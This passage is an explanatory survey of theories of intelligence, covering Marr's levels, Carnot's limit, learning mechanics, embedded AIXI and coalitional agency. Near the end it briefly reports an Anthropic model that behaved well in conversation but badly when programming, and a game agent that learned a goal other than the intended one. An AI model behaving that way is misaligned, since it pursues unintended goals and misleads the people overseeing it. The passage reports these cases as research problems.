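A theory of intelligence must do more than define it. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding a system that processes information requires explaining it at three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information, and the *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds up prices so that the customer pays the right amount, and it could do this with decimal or binary numbers, and with gears or microchips.

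For the ant, the computational level is finding the way home, the algorithmic level is keeping a running total of distances and directions, and the implementational level is the ant's nerve cells. Much of the disagreement between realists and pluralists is about which level matters. For example, an ant and a ship's navigator have a similar task at the computational level but almost nothing in common at the implementational level. The explanation claim concerns the computational level, while Soar and ACT-R also address the algorithmic level. The embodied view challenges the separation of levels, because a passive walker's legs do what an algorithm does in other robots.

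Deep learning doesn't yet divide into levels like this. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it is often unclear whether to explain a network's behaviour by its individual neurons, its layers, its training process or its data. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigour:

- *Conceptual rigour* means clear terms and assumptions. People who disagree about whether a model is intelligent may be judging different things, such as its performance and its efficiency.
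- *Epistemic rigour* means results that other researchers can reproduce, predictions that hold in new conditions, and explanations of why a method works.
- *Operational rigour* means that systems work reliably and that tests reflect how they will perform in use.

Modern AI has advanced mainly through operational rigour. Developers can measure a system on a benchmark and improve its score without understanding how it works. Nguyen cites some predictive successes, such as *scaling laws*, which forecast a network's final training loss from its size, data and computing power. But low loss is only indirectly related to what people mean by intelligence, and no comparable law predicts when a network will fail in unfamiliar conditions.

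### The precedent of the steam engine

Nguyen contrasts AI with sciences in which understanding came before reliable technology, but the steam engine is a precedent for the opposite order. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Only in 1824 did the French engineer Sadi Carnot ask how much work any engine could get from heat. He showed that the limit depends on the temperatures between which the engine works, not on its design or on whether it uses steam. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed this into modern thermodynamics in the 1850s. In today's form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

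1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C can convert at most 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Raising the boiler to 200°C raises the limit to 38%. The formula therefore tells engineers what to change as well as what is impossible, and a single engine that exceeded the limit would refute it. Carnot reached his result while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid, so a young theory can be partly wrong and still contain a lasting law.

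The comparison is encouraging for a theory of intelligence, but there is no agreed unit for what a mind produces, whereas engineers can measure the work of every engine in the same units. AIXI's optimality also depends on the theorist's arbitrary choice of reference machine, while Carnot's limit involves no such choice. Thermodynamics didn't make all engines alike or identify one that was best for every purpose, so a general theory of intelligence could coexist with many kinds of mind.

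### What a mature theory would have to supply

Taken together, these standards and the rival views suggest seven requirements:

1. *A boundary between agent and world.* The embodied view showed the need for this, because it is unclear whether a walker's legs belong to the controller or to its surroundings. Oldenburg and colleagues raise a similar problem with the octopus, which does much of its neural processing in its arms. A theory should say where to draw the line, or show that its results don't depend on it.
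2. *The costs of computation.* Simon, Russell and Wang showed that a good method for an unlimited machine can be a bad one for a machine that has to act soon. A theory should account for time, memory and energy, and say how to trade one for another.
3. *Generalisation.* Chollet's work on learning efficiency showed that skill alone reveals little about how a system will cope with something new. A theory should explain how experience of some cases helps with others, and state which regularities in the world it relies on.
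4. *Change over time.* The developmental view and the work on open-ended search showed that what a system can learn or discover next depends on what it has already found. A theory should describe that path as well as the finished system.
5. *The origin of goals.* Enactive theorists pointed out that the optimisation view starts with a reward already in place. A theory should explain how living things come to have goals, and how training can give a network a goal that differs from its reward.
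6. *A measure.* The optimisation view supplied the only formula in this debate that is meant to compare any two agents. Tests based on lists of abilities showed that a single total can hide a complete lack of one ability, so the measure may have to be a profile, with reasons for any weights used to combine its parts.
7. *Predictions that could fail.* The debate over whether everything is an optimiser showed that some objective fits any behaviour after the fact. A theory should rule out some results in advance, either with a limit that no system can exceed, like Carnot's, or with detailed forecasts of behaviour, like ACT-R's predictions of how long people take to remember.

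## Theories now under construction

No theory yet meets all seven requirements, but researchers are building several that meet some of them. The one closest to real AI systems describes how neural networks learn.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of neural network training is emerging, which it calls *learning mechanics*. In physics, mechanics studies how forces move objects. In training, the gradient of the loss acts as the force, moving a network through the space of its possible weights. Researchers know the equations exactly and can record every weight at every step, which biologists can't do for a brain. Training is still difficult to analyse because billions of weights affect one another at once.

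The case for optimism rests on five kinds of progress:

- *Solvable cases.* Mathematicians can solve the equations of some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can for the hydrogen atom.
- *Limits.* Networks often behave more simply as their layers become infinitely wide. Depending on how the designer scales its output, such a network either keeps the internal features it started with or learns new ones.
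- *Empirical laws.* Scaling laws are the best-known example.
- *Training settings.* Theory now tells engineers how to find a good learning rate (the size of each training step) on a small, cheap network and reuse it on a much wider one.
- *Universal behaviour.* Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A law about the curvature of the loss shows how precise such results can be. On a simple parabola with curvature c, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηc at each step, so it converges only if c is below 2/η. If η is 0.1, that threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, and each step overshoots but lands closer. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and each step lands further away. When researchers train a typical network on its whole dataset at every step, its sharpest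 curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there. They can explain why it stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues set seven aims for the mature theory. It should start from first principles, make mathematical statements and pass experimental tests. It should also cover training, internal features and final weights together, give simple insights, help engineers, and be explicit about where it stops applying.

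### A network that learns in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved one of the simplified cases. Their network is *linear*, meaning that its layers only multiply and add. Suppose it has to learn a pattern of strength s in its data, such as the link between being an animal and being able to move. Let a be the weight leading into the network's middle layer and b the weight leading out. The network's version of the pattern is their product, u = ab, and training should bring u up to s. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

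τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If a and b start out equal, these combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because u is tiny. It speeds up as u grows, and slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, it reaches s/2 after time (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1), so the network learns strong patterns sooner.

Now suppose the data contain a strong pattern that separates animals from plants (s = 4) and a weaker one that separates birds from fish (s = 1). If τ is 100 passes through the data and both patterns start at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

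| Pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 76 passes | 104 passes | 131 passes |
| Birds and fish | 235 passes | 345 passes | 455 passes |

When the network has half learned the first distinction, it has learned less than 1% of the second. Someone who tested it only occasionally might think it had suddenly gained a new ability around pass 300, although the training procedure never changed. Saxe and colleagues note that such networks reproduce some features of infant development, in which broad categories gradually divide into finer ones.

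The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering. But the formula also approximated the results of simulations that started from small random weights, including one of a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. A linear network is also very limited, since extra layers don't let it represent anything a single layer couldn't.

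No comparable solution exists for a large language model. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including how to predict the exponents in scaling laws before training and how to define the "features" that a network learns. They answer sceptics who expect AI to understand itself before people do by arguing that breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists working with AI. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found later in 2026 make that prediction less certain, but the theory would be just as valuable.

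Learning mechanics is strongest at describing change over time and making falsifiable predictions, and it has made some progress on generalisation. It offers little on agents, their boundaries or their goals. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics and place the study of a model's goals at the level of psychology. The theory centres on an objective, the loss, but this is the objective of the training process and not necessarily of the trained network.

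### Sparse compositionality

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) propose that learning is possible because the world has *sparse compositional* structure, meaning that complicated relationships consist of many simple steps, each of which depends on only a few things.

A table for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 32 yes-or-no inputs needs 2³² entries, or about 4.3 billion. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one answer is left, 31 tables with four entries each are enough, or 124 entries in all. A deep network whose layers match these steps has far less to learn than one that treats the function as a single table.

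Poggio and Gabrieli argue that this structure follows from efficient computability. Computers work by performing small operations, so any function they can calculate in a reasonable number of steps must break down into a reasonable number of those operations. This part of the proposal rests on theorems, but it doesn't show that a learner can find the steps. For example, a function that reports whether an odd number of its 32 inputs are "yes" can be calculated by combining inputs in pairs. But if the inputs are random, knowing 31 of them gives no information about the answer, so gradient descent usually finds no small improvements to make.

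The proposal therefore needs a second principle, *genericity*, which holds that the functions people and machines need to learn contain simple signals that point towards the solution. In a photograph, for instance, a patch of green is weak evidence of grass even before the viewer recognises any object. Poggio and Gabrieli call this principle more conjectural, but the proposal depends heavily on it, since no known method can learn many of the efficiently computable functions from examples. The proposal addresses generalisation and needs no agent or reward. It would become a stronger theory if researchers could measure how generic a task is and use this to predict how much data a network will need.

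### Ganguli's joint programme

Ganguli, who co-wrote the study of linear networks, wants to combine physics, neuroscience and AI into one science of intelligence. The programme has four parts: analysing neural networks with the tools of physics, learning from the brain's advantages over machines, running neural algorithms on quantum hardware, and building digital copies of brains to study and control them.

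An argument from physics helps explain why training doesn't get stuck. A network would be stuck at a point where every small change to its weights increased the loss. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 4 with two weights and about 1 in 10³⁰ with 100. The directions aren't independent in real networks, so this is only an intuition, but it suggests that when the loss is high, some small change will almost always reduce it.

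The second part of the programme has produced results on energy. Ganguli describes recent work that calculated the smallest error a molecular sensor can achieve with a given amount of energy. The best designs resemble a type of receptor found in every neuron. More generally, computers use energy to make their switches fast and extremely reliable, whereas the parts of a brain are slow and unreliable but work well enough in combination.

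Ganguli puts the energy gap between brains and language models at about six orders of magnitude, because a brain runs on 20 watts and training a language model can take tens of megawatts. Those figures measure power, and the gap in total energy is closer to four orders of magnitude. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. If training takes 20 megawatts for three months, it uses about 43,000 megawatt-hours, or about 12,000 times as much, but millions of people can then use the one trained model.

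The programme gives more weight to the resources that computation uses than most rival programmes do, and it also covers how brains and networks change as they learn. But it is a plan for research in several fields, with no central equation, and its parts could succeed or fail independently.

### Useful work and useful structure

Other researchers want to define intelligence itself in physical terms. Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts from the fact that erasing information has a minimum cost. If a memory holds one of two equally likely values and a machine resets it, nobody can recover the old value from the memory, and the machine must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fagan extends this principle, due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, to other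 conserved quantities such as angular momentum, and defines intelligence as

χ = W/I,

where W is the work an agent brings about in its environment and I is the amount of information it irreversibly processes, measured in *nats* (one bit is about 0.69 nats). W counts only the difference from what would have happened if the agent had been passive, so an agent gets no credit for watching a landslide. If a controller erases 100 nats of sensor data and causes 500 joules of work, it scores 5 joules per nat. A controller that gets the same result from 50 nats scores 10.

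This measure gives a high score for producing a large effect with little computation, but doing so doesn't always take intelligence. Someone who presses a detonator releases a great deal of energy with one simple decision. A mathematician who proves a theorem moves almost nothing, and scores poorly unless W includes everything people later do with the proof. Fagan offers a second version that counts only work towards a specified goal. This excludes pointless explosions, but it reintroduces an objective and doesn't raise the mathematician's score much.

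Fagan also proposes drawing the boundary between agent and world around whichever self-contained system makes these scores highest. Few rival theories offer any rule for this, but applying Fagan's would mean calculating the scores for many possible boundaries, and calculating even one score for an animal or a data centre would be hard.

Boris Djordjevic, who runs a company that makes AI tools, thinks the numerator should be something inside the agent. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, points out that crystals and hurricanes also build order but aren't intelligent. In this account, the order that matters is information that helps a system to predict and control what is important to it. If C is the amount of such information, beyond what the system's recent observations already provide, then the efficiency with which it learns is

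ΔC/W_diss,

the gain in useful information divided by the energy dissipated in learning it.

To illustrate the formula, Djordjevic imagines three agents that each see two bits. One bit determines which action is safe, and the other is irrelevant. Each agent trains for eight rounds, and energy is counted in units of kT ln 2:

| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Energy used | Efficiency | Success in new environments |
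|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| The irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two agents do equally well in training, but the second wastes memory and energy on the irrelevant bit and copes less well as irrelevant details multiply. Susanne Still and colleagues supported the general point in 2012 by proving that a system that stores information with no predictive value must dissipate at least a corresponding amount of energy.

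The energies in the table are theoretical minimums calculated for an assumed number of erasures, not measurements. Djordjevic says that measuring useful structure in real systems remains an open problem. The closest existing measurements are probably those of Stanford's Intelligence per Watt benchmark, which relates AI models' performance to their power use but doesn't estimate useful structure. The formula also gives a model a score of zero once it stops learning, so Djordjevic uses separate measures for what a system already knows and for how many environments it can handle. And someone has to decide what counts as useful, which for a machine usually means specifying an objective.

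### Agents that are part of the world they predict

The boundary causes a different problem for AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser. The model places AIXI outside its environment, as a player is outside a video game. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a program could produce, but no program can produce AIXI's own behaviour, so they exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

Adding the missing world to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players each put down a coin in each round, and Ann wins if the coins match while Ben wins if they differ. At first each expects the other to follow a simple repeating pattern. Ann works out Ben's pattern and matches it, but that strategy isn't on Ben's list. If Ben adds it, his best strategy changes to something that isn't on Ann's list, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a solution needs a set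 of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of players who use that same set. Each player's beliefs then have a *grain of truth*, meaning they give some probability to what is really going on.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) found such a set with the help of *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts, so any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result for agents: an environment in the set can contain other agents as powerful as the one making the predictions.

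Some reflective oracles are also *limit-computable*. A program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result from binary symbols to larger alphabets.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the simpler idea of having AIXI predict its own actions and its observations as one sequence. They showed that this can fail even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will be a copy, although a person would see the pattern within a few rounds.

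No program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities. These can add up to less than 1 because the predictor allows for the sequence ending. For example, it might give 0.6 to a copy, almost nothing to the alternative and 0.4 to an ending. Rescaling the first two to add up to 1 raises the probability of a copy to nearly 1. With this change, the predictor eventually learns any environment that involves no chance, but it isn't known whether it can learn those that do.

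*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and has the agent consider whole universes that include itself. The agent's own choice then becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%, and exact copies should both cooperate.

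Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting earns more whatever the other does. A defender can answer that exact copies never choose differently. The framework also gives agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. A universe that runs the same 1,000-bit program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs of that length, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will consider the first more likely.

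The main theorem is that if every agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, the agents eventually behave in a nearly stable way, with each doing almost the best it can according to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself and the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes, a weakness AIXI shares. This line of work has made more progress than any other on the boundary between agent and world, at least in theory. But reward remains central and its origin unexplained, and the agents need unlimited computing power.

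### Minds as coalitions

Richard Ngo, who had earlier compared intelligence with evolutionary fitness, drops the assumption that an agent has one objective. His 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* describes an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that have their own goals and beliefs, bid for influence and vote on decisions. "Scale-free" means that the same account should apply to part of a mind, a whole person and a company.

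The obvious alternative is to merge the sub-agents into one utility maximiser. Suppose that the sub-agents and the merged agent all maximise expected utility with the same beliefs, and that the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the sub-agents are. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the merged agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities.

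Ngo considers this too rigid. Suppose one part of a person wants to write a novel and another wants to see friends, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gains 1 point from an evening spent on what it wants. The weighted sum is highest if the person writes every evening. A coalition could instead give each part a budget to bid for evenings, so that the sociable part would win some of them.

A defender of the merged agent can reply that the example leaves out diminishing returns. If the fifth evening of writing is worth less than the first, maximising a weighted sum will also produce a mixture. Fairness is harder to represent with a weighted sum. If the two parts have equal weights and want different films, the sum is the same whether the agent chooses one film outright or tosses a coin. A coalition may insist on the coin, and this preference violates the independence axiom, as active inference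 also can. The coalition then has to accept the result of the toss, because otherwise it would have the same reason to toss again.

Merging also requires each part to report honestly how much it wants something, but each part gains by exaggerating. Bidding can reduce this problem. In a single auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder gains by overstating what winning is worth. Voting is less reliable. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when voters rank three or more options, every fixed voting rule under which any option can win either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

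Ngo's essay is a sketch and has no theorem comparable to Harsanyi's. Its idea would fit the Anthropic model that behaved well in conversation and badly when programming, since different sub-agents might be in control. But some coalition of sub-agents would fit almost any inconsistent behaviour, just as some utility function fits any behaviour. To test the idea, researchers would have to identify the sub-agents in advance and predict which would prevail in a new situation. Success would count against the forecast that capable systems come to have a single objective.

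### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Requirements it helps with | Firmest result | Largest gap | Is an objective central? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Generalisation, change over time, predictions | When a linear network learns each pattern | Agents and their goals | Yes, but it belongs to training |
| Sparse compositionality | Generalisation | Efficiently computable functions break into small steps | Which functions a network can learn | No |
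| Ganguli's programme | Costs of computation, change over time | Energy limits on molecular sensors | A theory that joins its parts | No |
| Fagan's useful work | Boundary, costs of computation, a measure | A minimum cost for erasing information | Achievements with little physical effect | Only in one version |
| Djordjevic's useful structure | Costs of computation, a measure | Useless memory wastes energy | Measuring usefulness in real systems | Yes, in deciding what is useful |
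| Embedded universal AI | Boundary | Agents can predict their equals consistently | Limited computing power | Yes |
| Coalitional agency | Boundary between parts and whole | None of its own | A formal model | In the parts, but not necessarily the whole |

Learning mechanics and embedded universal AI have the most developed mathematics, but little work connects them. Learning mechanics describes the training of real networks and has no account of agents, while embedded universal AI describes agents that no computer could run. None of the candidate theories yet explains where goals come from, though learning mechanics might help with part of that problem. The video-game agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training for either goal. A theory that predicts which patterns a network learns first might be able to predict, before training, which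 goal it would acquire.
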